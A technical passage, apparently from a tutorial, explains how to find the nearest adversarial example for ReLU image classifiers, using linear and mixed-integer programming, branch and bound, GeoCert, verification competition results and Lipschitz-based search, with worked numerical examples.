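The solver treats pixel values as continuous, but stored images use whole brightness levels, so rounding the solution can undo the label change. On a scale of 0 to 255, the example's solution (0.95, 0.55) is (242.25, 140.25), which rounds to (242, 140). Score B is then about 0.998, and the label is A again.

To prevent this, Bastani and colleagues require the rival label's score to exceed every other label's by a margin of at least α. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, or about 0.002, so in the example it can lower score B by at most 0.004. With α = 0.004, the solver returns (0.952, 0.552), which rounds to (243, 141). Score B is then about 1.006, and the label is B.

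An image has hundreds of pixels, so the effects of rounding can add up to much more. When generating images for further training, Bastani and colleagues set α to 3.0. If the network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, a lead of 3.0 makes the rival label about 20 times (e³) as probable as any other.

However, a margin of 3.0 will not suit every network, because scores have no common unit. In the example, score B never exceeds 1.5 in the seed's region, so any margin above 0.5 makes the programme infeasible. A larger margin also means a larger distance, so the tightest upper bound comes from the smallest margin that keeps rounding from undoing the label change.

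### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In their 2016 experiments, Bastani and colleagues compared the linear programme with L-BFGS-B, the approximate search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. L-BFGS-B follows gradients to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a penalty for not yet having the rival label. Both methods targeted the second-ranked label and took about 1.5 seconds per image.

The MNIST classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ReLU activations. The limit ε was 20 brightness levels, or about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear programme found an adversarial frequency of 7.15%, against 1.32% for L-BFGS-B. Both methods can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the higher frequency is closer to the true value.

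It is less certain how much of this gap comes from linear programming itself. Bastani and colleagues describe L-BFGS-B as minimising the L-infinity distance, but Szegedy and colleagues stated their problem in L2. If the software that Bastani and colleagues ran still used L2, they scored it on a distance it was not minimising.

A faster method changes every pixel by 20 levels at once, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. It did even worse, finding just one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images.

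Bastani and colleagues also used the examples for *fine-tuning*, in which a trained network continues its training with the new examples added to the training set. They fine-tuned one copy of LeNet on examples from L-BFGS-B and another on examples from the linear programme, and then measured every network with both methods. After two rounds, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS-B | Frequency by linear programme |
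|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS-B examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear programme examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS-B examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS-B, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear programme. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the L-BFGS-B examples. Fine-tuning on the linear programme's examples gave a clear improvement on both measures, with a cut of 30% when measured with the linear programme and 15% with L-BFGS-B. A tester who retrains a network on generated inputs should therefore check it with a different generator.

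The severities were all between 10.9 and 12.8 levels, too close together to say much given how easily severity can mislead.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Bastani and colleagues tested a 23-layer network-in-network model with 91.31% accuracy. Its adversarial frequency was 61.5%, with an average distance of only 2.82 levels. One round of fine-tuning reduced the frequency only slightly, to 59.6%, and increased the average distance to 3.88 levels, while accuracy fell to 90.35%. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor, so the method could still handle a network this deep.

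### Later work with fixed patterns

Researchers still solve linear programmes with a fixed pattern, but usually as one step in a longer search. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, solve one in the seed's region, step slightly past the solution in the same direction, and solve another in the region they have entered. They repeat this until the result stops improving. They fix a maximum distance and maximise the rival label's lead, so a positive lead means the label has changed.

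They tested this on 50 MNIST images and a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They limited the total change to each image to 5 (an L1 distance) and the running time to an hour per image. In 10% of cases, their method found an adversarial example when Gurobi, a leading commercial solver working on the whole network, did not.

A single walk can get stuck. If the example network's seed is (0.6, 0.2) and the L-infinity limit is 0.3, the first programme returns (0.9, 0.5), where score B is 0.9. Both values have then changed by the full 0.3, so the walk stops with the label still A, although other inputs within 0.3 of the seed have label B. Tong and colleagues therefore start walks from many points.

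Solving a linear programme at every step also becomes slow in large networks. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, compared the walk with gradient steps on networks with random weights, maximising an output instead of changing a label. The linear programmes did best on the smallest networks, but gradient steps, which need much less computation, did better than they did on larger ones.

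Similar programmes appear in research on *counterfactual explanations*, which tell a person what small change to the input would have led to a different decision. For example, they can tell a rejected borrower what would have got the loan approved. Finding that change is the nearest-input problem with a label target, often with extra constraints, such as keeping the borrower's age fixed.

In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) replace the linear programme with a formula. For L-infinity, this is the earlier formula for a single neuron, with the gap in scores replacing |u| and the slopes replacing the weights. In the example, the gap is 0.7 and both slopes are 1, which gives 0.35 again. Pal and colleagues prove that the formula is exact if the straight path to the new input stays in one region. The path often leaves the region, so they apply the formula at many points in different regions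 and check each candidate on the network itself.

They tested DASH on four sets of tabular data with L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. An exact solver proved the true minimum in 3,448 cases, and DASH came within 1% of it in 82.7% of those. DASH's median running time across all cases was 0.061 seconds.

Omitting the sign constraints without checking the result can fail completely. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) solved 54 programmes for three large image classifiers, using the linear formula that holds at the seed without constraining the new input to the seed's region. None of the 54 solutions had the seed's activation pattern, and none changed the label. Armenta minimised L1 distance, which favours large changes to a few values, and every solution pushed at least one value to its limit. These large changes switched other neurons, so the formula no longer applied.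 The lazy method of Bastani and colleagues also starts without the sign constraints, but it adds any that the solution violates. On Armenta's classifiers, it would have either found an input that changed the label or reported that the programme was infeasible. Infeasibility seems more likely because the regions are so small.

Two other recent papers on counterfactual explanations, *CONFEX* (2025) and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), use mixed-integer programmes, in which the solver also sets each ReLU to on or off instead of keeping a fixed pattern. The 2026 paper requires a margin of only 0.0001 for the new label. This is far above the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁸ but far below the margin Bastani and colleagues needed for rounded images.

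## Finding the true L-infinity minimum across activation patterns

The linear programme for the seed's own activation pattern found a label change at distance 0.35 but could not find a closer one under another pattern. The example network has only four patterns, so we can solve a separate programme for each. The programmes differ only in their sign constraints and the formula for score B.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Condition for label B | Closest input | Distance |
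|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≥ 1 | (0.95, 0.55) | 0.35 |
| on | on | −6·x1 + 8·x2 − 0.5 ≥ 1 | (0.35, 0.45) | 0.25 |
| off | on | 7·x2 − 7·x1 ≥ 1 | (0.179, 0.321) | 0.421 |
| off | off | 0 ≥ 1 | none | none |

The true minimum is therefore 0.25, and searching only the seed's activation pattern overestimates it by 40%. At (0.35, 0.45), u1 = 0.3 and u2 = 0.1, so score B is 0.3 + 7·0.1 = 1, as required.

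The boundary where neuron 2 switches on is 0.2 from the seed, and the closest label change lies beyond it. Moving both inputs by d raises score B by at most 2d on the seed's side of the boundary but by up to 14d on the far side, so the last 0.05 of the move is enough to close most of the gap.

In the third row, the sign constraint on neuron 1 raises the minimum distance from 0.271 to 0.421. The label condition alone can be met at 0.271, but the input at that distance, (0.329, 0.471), has neuron 1 on, and this row requires x1 + x2 to be at most 0.5.

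### Why checking every pattern fails

Two neurons require solving four linear programmes, but the digit classifier, with 152 hidden neurons, could require 2¹⁵². At a billion programmes a second, solving them all would take about 2 × 10²⁹ years.

A cleverer method can skip most patterns, but probably not in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) cites that result for the problem here, finding the L-infinity distance to the nearest label change. All NP-complete problems can be translated into one another, so a fast method for one would solve them all, but nobody has found such a method.

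The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, such as "p or not q or r", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. A small ReLU network can encode this question. Let p, q and r be inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

max(0, q − p − r)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting one such neuron per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

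The inputs could still take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output to rule these out. For each input p, it adds

max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero is then the same as asking whether the clauses have a solution. Any fast method for ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT too.

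NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are far easier. Reluplex is a solver that combines logic with linear arithmetic and handles ReLU constraints directly. Katz and colleagues tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, and they found that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

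### A ReLU with a 0/1 variable

A mixed-integer programme can describe all the patterns at once. Each ReLU gets an extra variable a, which must be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and the solver chooses its value. The encoding also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound h on the neuron's weighted sum u, with l below zero and h above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

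v ≥ u

v ≥ 0

v ≤ u − l·(1 − a)

v ≤ h·a

a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes v ≤ u. Together with the first, it forces v = u, and the second then requires u to be at least zero. If a = 0, the fourth constraint becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0 and the first constraint requires u to be at most zero. In each case the remaining constraints have no effect, provided l and h are correct. If h is too low or l too high, the encoding excludes real inputs and the answer may be wrong.

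Neuron 2 of the example computes x2 − x1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so its bounds are −1 and 1, and its constraints are:

v2 ≥ x2 − x1

v2 ≥ 0

v2 ≤ x2 − x1 + (1 − a2)

v2 ≤ a2

a2 is 0 or 1

The same method applies to neuron 1, whose bounds are −0.5 and 1.5. The distance constraints, the legal range and the condition v1 + 7·v2 ≥ 1 do not change. This single programme covers all four activation patterns, and its minimum is 0.25.

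L-infinity distance needs no additional 0/1 variables, but max-pooling layers need one for each neuron in a pooling group, and exactly one variable per group must be 1. Tjeng and colleagues drop any neuron from the group whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, since it can never be the largest.

### Branch and bound

Solvers handle 0/1 variables by *branch and bound*. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. This is a relaxation, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver branches by creating one copy with a = 0 and another with a = 1. It repeats this within each copy, and discards any copy whose lower bound is no lower than the distance of a solution it has already found.

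On the example, this takes five linear programmes:

| Neurons fixed so far | Minimum distance | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | branches on neuron 2 |
| neuron 2 off | 0.267 | sets this branch aside |
| neuron 2 on | 0.229 | branches on neuron 1 |
| neuron 2 on, neuron 1 on | 0.25 | records the solution (0.35, 0.45) |
| neuron 2 on, neuron 1 off | 0.421 | discards this branch |

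The first minimum is zero because fractional values let neurons output more than they should. At the seed, u2 is −0.4, so v2 should be 0. But with a2 = 0.3, the constraints allow v2 to be as high as 0.3, which would add 2.1 to score B. The relaxed programme therefore meets the target without changing the input.

Fixing neuron 2 removes this error. If neuron 2 is off, v2 = 0, and the relaxed constraints on neuron 1 allow v1 to reach 0.75·(x1 + x2). The target then requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.333, and the closest such input is 0.267 away. Once the solver has found an input at distance 0.25 that really changes the label, it can discard this branch without fixing neuron 1 as on or off. It never solves the programme for the seed's own pattern.

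Branch and bound solves five programmes where enumeration needed four, so it gains nothing on a network this small. In a larger network, though, discarding a branch with 50 undecided neurons rules out up to 2⁵⁰ patterns at once.

If time runs out, the method still gives bounds on the true minimum. The best solution so far is an upper bound, and the smallest minimum among the open branches is a lower bound. In the example, the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.229 and then to 0.25, where it equals the upper bound, which proves that 0.25 is the true minimum.

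### Why tight bounds matter

The bounds l and h determine how much the fractional values can distort the result. Suppose a tester replaced neuron 1's bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 with the symmetric pair −1.5 and 1.5. Both pairs are valid and would give the same final answer, but with neuron 2 off, the relaxed minimum would fall from 0.267 to 0.1. This is below 0.25, so the solver would have to split the branch instead of discarding it.

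The fastest way to find bounds is *interval arithmetic*, which uses the lowest and highest value of each input to calculate the lowest and highest possible value of each weighted sum, then passes these ranges to the next layer. The bounds are exact in the first hidden layer but can be much too wide in later layers, because the calculation lets each value vary independently even though they all depend on the same input. Solving linear programmes for the smallest and largest possible u gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

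Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic, then solve linear programmes only for neurons that might still be either on or off. A neuron is always off if h is zero or less, and always on if l is zero or more. In either case the neuron is *stable*, and it needs no 0/1 variable or further tightening.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on how far the input can move. Within 0.1 of the example's seed, u1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and u2 between −0.6 and −0.2, so both neurons are stable and one linear programme is enough. Neither neuron is stable if the input can move up to 0.25 from the seed.

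Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each part of this design using an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The task was to decide whether changing pixels by up to 0.1 each could alter the label.

| Version of the method | Average seconds per image | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.52 | 0% |
| Linear programmes without interval arithmetic first | 7.77 | 0% |
| Bounds for all legal images instead of those within 0.1 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
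| Symmetric bounds | 4,598 | 3% |

The third row excludes about an hour spent computing bounds that the solver could reuse for every image. With the full method, the solver explored an average of two branches per image, and in at least half of the cases it didn't need to branch.

The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. These are further results for MNIST classifiers with the same limit of 0.1:

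| Classifier | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

*Certified training* penalises a network if a computed bound can't rule out label changes near the training images. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples instead. The two small convolutional classifiers have the same architecture, but the second took nearly 40 times as long because more of its neurons were unstable.

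The method found minimum distances on small MNIST classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The largest network Tjeng and colleagues tried had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, so most of them had no correct label to preserve. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can handle an accurate network of the same size.

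The exact answers also show how many label changes an approximate search misses. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong label and moves the input back whenever it goes beyond the limit. For the small convolutional classifier with a limit of 0.1, 4.38% of test images were misclassified or could be made so, and PGD found 4.11%. For a similar classifier with a limit of 0.4, the true figure was 48.98% and PGD found 39.22%. The images it missed tended to be those whose nearest label change was close to the limit.

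### Starting from a known adversarial example

Any known adversarial example can speed up the integer programme. If one is at distance 0.35, the solver can ignore every input farther away. The smaller search area gives tighter bounds and leaves fewer unstable neurons.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, run PGD first and use the distance to the closest adversarial example it finds as this limit. In their illustration, a network has three inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer. PGD finds a label change at distance 1. Within that distance, one neuron is always off and another is always on, so the programme needs a 0/1 variable only for the third.

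In the example network, the programme for the seed's pattern can play the part of PGD. Its answer of 0.35 narrows the bounds for neuron 1 from (−0.5, 1.5) to (−0.25, 1) and those for neuron 2 from (−1, 1) to (−0.95, 0.3). Both neurons remain unstable, but the relaxed programmes improve:

| Branch | Minimum with the original bounds | Minimum with the limit of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 off | 0.267 | 0.35 |
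| Neuron 2 on | 0.229 | 0.24 |

The first branch can no longer improve on the known solution, so the solver can discard it immediately.

Zhu and colleagues report that their tool, Agrify, was up to 69 times faster than three other exact verifiers, with the biggest gains on adversarially trained networks. Like Bastani and colleagues, they target only the second-ranked label by default. Their illustration also minimises the sum of the changes, although they define robustness by the largest change, so a tester who copies it needs to minimise the shared distance d instead.

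### Bracketing the minimum

A tester doesn't always need the exact distance. A lower bound and an upper bound that are close together may be enough, and both can take little computation to find.

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound. Suppose that neither input of the example moves by more than D. Then u1 is at most 0.3 + 2D and u2 is at most 2D − 0.4. If D is 0.2 or less, neuron 2 contributes nothing and score B is at most 0.7. If D is larger, score B is at most

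(0.3 + 2D) + 7·(2D − 0.4) = 16D − 2.5

This is below 1 for every D below 0.21875, so no label change exists within that distance. The programme for the seed's pattern gives an upper bound of 0.35. Together, these bounds place the answer between 0.21875 and 0.35 without using any 0/1 variables. The exact answer is 0.25.

The lower bound is too low because the calculation uses an increase in x1 to bound u1 and a decrease in x1 to bound u2, and no single input can do both. For an input with both neurons on, combining the formulas before taking the extremes gives 14D − 2.5, which reaches 1 at D = 0.25.

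*Symbolic* interval analysis avoids some of this error by passing formulas written in terms of the original inputs from layer to layer, instead of ranges. In a small example network from Zhu and colleagues, it narrows an output's range from [−7, 5] to [−3, 1].

On trained networks, lower bounds that are quick to compute can be far below the true minimum. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of these bounds with the exact minimum distance on MNIST classifiers, and under L-infinity the best bound was less than half that distance.

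If a solver can only check whether a label change exists within a given distance, the tester can narrow the bracket by *binary search*. Each check uses the distance halfway between the two bounds. If the solver finds a label change, this distance becomes the new upper bound. Otherwise it becomes the new lower bound. In the example, the first check, at 0.284, finds a label change. Six checks reduce the bracket to less than one brightness level. When the solver finds a label change, it also returns the input, and if this is closer than the distance checked, the tester can use its distance as the upper bound instead.

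### Finding the extremes of an output

We can also answer each of these questions by finding the highest value that score B reaches within the given distance. If that value is below score A, the label does not change. In networks where both scores vary, the tester maximises score B minus score A instead.

In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), Dutta, Jha and colleagues find such extremes by alternating between a local search and an integer programme. The local search follows the gradient upwards until it can't improve the output. The integer programme then looks for any input whose output is higher than the best value so far by a small fixed amount. If it finds one, the local search continues from there; otherwise, the best value so far is within that amount of the true maximum.

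Suppose we want the highest score B within 0.3 of the example's seed, to within 0.01:

1. The local search starts at the seed and climbs to (0.9, 0.5), where score B is 0.9. This is the same point where the walk of Tong and colleagues got stuck.
2. The integer programme looks for a score of at least 0.91. It might return (0.35, 0.45), where the score is 1.
3. The local search climbs from there to (0.3, 0.5), where the score is 1.7.
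4. The integer programme looks for a score of at least 1.71 and is infeasible.

The maximum is therefore between 1.7 and 1.71, and some input within 0.3 gets a different label. A tester who only needed to know whether such an input exists could have stopped at the second step.

The local search takes little compute and makes most of the progress, while the integer programme gets it out of local optima. Each integer programme except the last can stop at the first input that qualifies, which is usually easier than finding the best one. The last has to rule out every pattern, so it needs the same kind of exhaustive proof as before. According to Tjeng and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues used symmetric bounds in their encoding, so the Dutta programmes would probably run much faster with separate values for l and h.

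### Searching outwards through the regions

Jordan and colleagues use the geometry of the linear regions instead of 0/1 variables. Their algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the seed's region and explores neighbouring regions in order of distance from the seed until it reaches a point where the label changes.

Each region has flat walls, and crossing one either switches a neuron on or off or changes the label. Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions fit together face to face, with no wall meeting only part of another, and that crossing a wall almost always switches exactly one neuron. Computing the L-infinity distance from the seed to a wall takes one linear programme.

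GeoCert keeps a list of walls it has found but not yet crossed. At each step it takes the nearest one. If this wall is a label boundary, its distance is the exact answer. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's walls to the list. On the example, it works like this:

1. The seed's region has a wall at 0.15, where neuron 1 switches off, and another at 0.2, where neuron 2 switches on. It also has a label boundary at 0.35.
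2. GeoCert crosses the wall at 0.15. The region with both neurons off contains no label boundary, and its only new wall is at 0.35.
3. It crosses the wall at 0.2. The region with both neurons on has a label boundary at 0.25 and another wall at 0.35.
4. The label boundary at 0.25 is now the nearest item on the list, so GeoCert stops.

The distance to the nearest wall on the list is always a lower bound on the distance to a label change, because an input has to get past one of those walls before its label can change. In the example, this bound rises from 0.15 to 0.2 and then to 0.25, and GeoCert never enters the fourth region. The repeated linear programmes of Tong and colleagues also move from one region to the next, but they follow a single path and prove nothing about the regions they miss.

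On its own, this search has to visit every region closer to the seed than the answer. A Lipschitz constant can reduce the number of regions it visits. In the example, score B can change by at most 14 per unit of L-infinity distance. At the seed, it is 0.7 below score A, so no label change can be closer than 0.7 / 14 = 0.05. GeoCert can therefore start with this lower bound.

It can also add the same kind of estimate to the distance of each wall. On the wall at 0.15, score B is zero, so an input that crosses it must move at least another 1/14 before the label can change, which raises the wall's value to about 0.221. The value for the wall at 0.2 rises to 0.25. The lower bound after exploring only the seed's region is then 0.221 instead of 0.15. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is NP-hard, but an overestimate still gives a valid, though weaker, lower bound.

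Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with integer programming on two small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. These are the average L-infinity results for 128 images. Fast-Lip is a quick method that gives only a lower bound.

| Hidden neurons | Method | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Fast-Lip | 0.136 | 0.010 |
| 70 | GeoCert | 0.191 | 1.300 |
| 70 | Integer programme | 0.191 | 0.947 |
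| 40 | Fast-Lip | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| 40 | GeoCert | 0.187 | 4.031 |
| 40 | Integer programme | 0.187 | 0.689 |

The two exact methods give the same results, and integer programming is faster. Jordan and colleagues argue that GeoCert is more useful when there isn't enough time to finish. On a network with 60 hidden neurons and a five-minute limit per image, GeoCert gave higher lower bounds than integer programming on every image they tried.

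That comparison favours GeoCert because the integer programme tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not report a bound of 1.9 even if it could prove one. It also didn't minimise the distance directly, which would have produced a rising lower bound. The distances in this experiment are above 1, but the L-infinity distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so the result doesn't show which method is better under L-infinity. Integer programming looks like the better choice for a tester who wants the exact L-infinity minimum on a small network.

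### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

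Each query in the competition is a yes-or-no question, often whether any input within a fixed L-infinity distance of an image has a different label. The tool must either return such an input, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. The competition does not measure minimum distances, but a tester can use these tools to find the nearest label change by binary search, which takes several queries per image.

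These four tools solved the most of the 3,373 queries in the main track:

| Tool | Queries solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses branch and bound but replaces most of the linear programmes with a faster calculation. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions and passes these through the layers, which a graphics processor can do for many branches at once. It then adjusts these functions by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses the integer programme of Tjeng and colleagues. Vibecheck, which came second, combines similar methods. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding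 assistant.

Tools have become much faster on small networks. In the original ACAS Xu experiments, some of the 186 queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per query. Four tools also solved all 100 queries in a set that encodes 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. This is consistent with the hardness result, because random problems of this size aren't necessarily the worst case.

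Image classifiers are harder, and the distances that tools can handle are small. Two sets of queries specify both the networks and the L-infinity limit:

| Networks | Limit in brightness levels | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with about 70,000 parameters each | 1 | 123 of 200 |
| Six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all with certified training | 1, 2 or 8 | 38 of 60 |

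The organisers of both sets deliberately chose difficult queries, so these shares understate what the tool can do on ordinary images. Before the selection, α,β-CROWN had run on all 60,000 test images for the six convolutional networks, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and timed out on only 5%. But certified training makes networks easier to verify and often less accurate. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a limit of 8 levels correctly classified only 57% to 58% of unaltered images.

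One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, far more than the winner. This set can't confirm that those proofs are correct, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false claim of proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

The tools can handle much larger networks if the queries are easy enough. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 queries within 100 seconds each. It also solved all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But some of those 18 queries allowed changes to only one pixel, so the VGG-16 result is weak evidence of how far it could search if every pixel could change.

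A bug in one of these tools can produce a false proof. SoundnessBench tests for this using problems with counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find, so any claimed proof for these problems is wrong. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it, and NeuralSAT received eight. A tester can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly simple check for a lower bound. Running a second, independent tool is a sensible precaution when the bound matters.

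A tester who mainly wants failing inputs may not need an exact verifier for most seeds. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries a single round of bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It therefore makes sense to run a gradient search first and use the exact verifier only for seeds where the search finds nothing or where the tester needs to know that no closer label change exists.

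## Finding the fewest changes by global optimisation

Under L-infinity, the closest input to the example's seed with a different label is (0.35, 0.45). Both values have changed by 0.25, so its L0 distance is 2. An L0 search can find an input with only one changed value. If x1 stays at 0.6 and x2 rises from 0.2 to 0.64, score B is 0.74 + 7·0.04 = 1.02, which is enough to change the label.

In an L0 search, a tester chooses which inputs to change and what values to give them. There are finitely many subsets of inputs to try, and for each one the tester searches over continuous values while keeping every other input fixed at the seed. The tester can try all subsets of one input, then all subsets of two, and so on. The L0 distance is the size of the first subset that can be changed to reach the target.

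### Ranking the inputs of a single neuron

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the tester can skip the search. The neuron's u is a weighted sum, so the amount each input adds doesn't depend on the other inputs. For the neuron to switch on, u has to rise by |u|. An input with a positive weight w and seed value s can add at most w·(1 − s), by rising to 1. An input with a negative weight can add at most |w|·s, by falling to 0. The tester sorts the inputs by these amounts and adds up the amounts from the largest until the total reaches |u|. To switch a neuron off, the tester moves each input the other way.

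Suppose a neuron computes u = 3a − 2b + c + 0.5e − 3.5, and the seed gives u = −2:

| Input | Weight | Seed value | Largest increase in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| b | −2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| c | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Changing b alone can add only 1.4, but changing both b and c can add 2.3, so the L0 distance is 2. Ranking by weight alone would have started with a, which is nearly at its limit and can add the least.

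For neuron 2 of the example network, x1 can add 0.6 and x2 can add 0.8. Either is more than the 0.4 needed, so the L0 distance is 1.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that this ranking is exact when every input is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to inputs between 0 and 1, because the k largest contributions still add up to more than any other k.

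The rule assumes that the tester may change each input freely. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete, even for a single neuron, when the 0/1 inputs must satisfy a second linear condition. Changing the inputs with the k largest contributions may then break that condition, so the tester has to look for other combinations.

### Why ranking fails in deeper layers

Beyond the first hidden layer, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose a network has four inputs p, q, r and s, all zero at the seed, and these scores:

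score A = 1.6

score B = 2·max(0, p + q − 0.8) + 0.6·r + 0.5·s

On its own, r can raise score B by 0.6, s by 0.5, and p and q by 0.4 each. If the tester changes them in that order, the score reaches 0.6, then 1.1, then 1.5, and passes 1.6 only after all four changes. But changing only p and q is enough, because together they raise score B to 2.4. A ranking of single inputs can't show this, because most of the first change goes towards overcoming the −0.8 and the second then counts in full.

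Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-complete for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs, by translating the *vertex cover* problem into it. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line.

A network with one hidden layer can encode this question. It has one input per point, all zero at the seed, and one neuron per line. For a line between points p and q, the neuron is

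max(0, 1 − p − q)

Score A is the sum of these neurons, and score B is always 0.5. Any line with both ends at zero adds 1 to score A, so the label can change only if every line has at least one changed end. Setting the changed inputs to 1 then brings score A to zero. The smallest set of inputs that can be changed to switch the label is therefore a smallest vertex cover, even if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1.

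### Lipschitz optimisation with one input

After picking a subset, the tester must find the values that come closest to the target. For a label target, this means making the *lead* of the seed's label as small as possible. In the example network, the lead is score A minus score B, and the label changes when it falls to zero.

A Lipschitz constant K keeps the search from stopping at a local minimum. If the lead is w(y) at some sampled value y, then at any other value x it is at least

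w(y) − K·|x − y|

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, build their tool DeepGO on this inequality. Between two neighbouring samples a and b, it gives two sloping lines that the lead can't go below. The lines meet at

y = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K)

and their height there is

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2

Across the whole range, these lines form a sawtooth below the true curve. The sawtooth's lowest point is a lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest value sampled so far is an upper bound. DeepGO samples next at the sawtooth's lowest point, which replaces that point with two higher ones. It stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

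Suppose the example's seed were (0.6, 0.1) and only x1 could change. To find a valid K, the tester can multiply the weights through the layers. Each hidden neuron changes by at most 1 per unit of x1, so score B changes by at most 1 + 7 = 8. (The true steepest slope is 7, because the two neurons push score B in opposite directions.) The search starts at the two ends of the range, where the lead is 0.3 and 0.4. The first tooth is at x1 = 0.494 and has a height of 0.35 − 4 = −3.65. The bounds then improve as follows:

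| Samples so far | Lower bound on the lead | Lowest lead found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.65 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1.37 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.38 | 0.3 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

After nine samples, the lower bound is above zero, which proves that no value of x1 changes the label. A tester who only needs to know whether x1 can change the label can stop here. One sample with a lead below zero would have shown that a label change exists.

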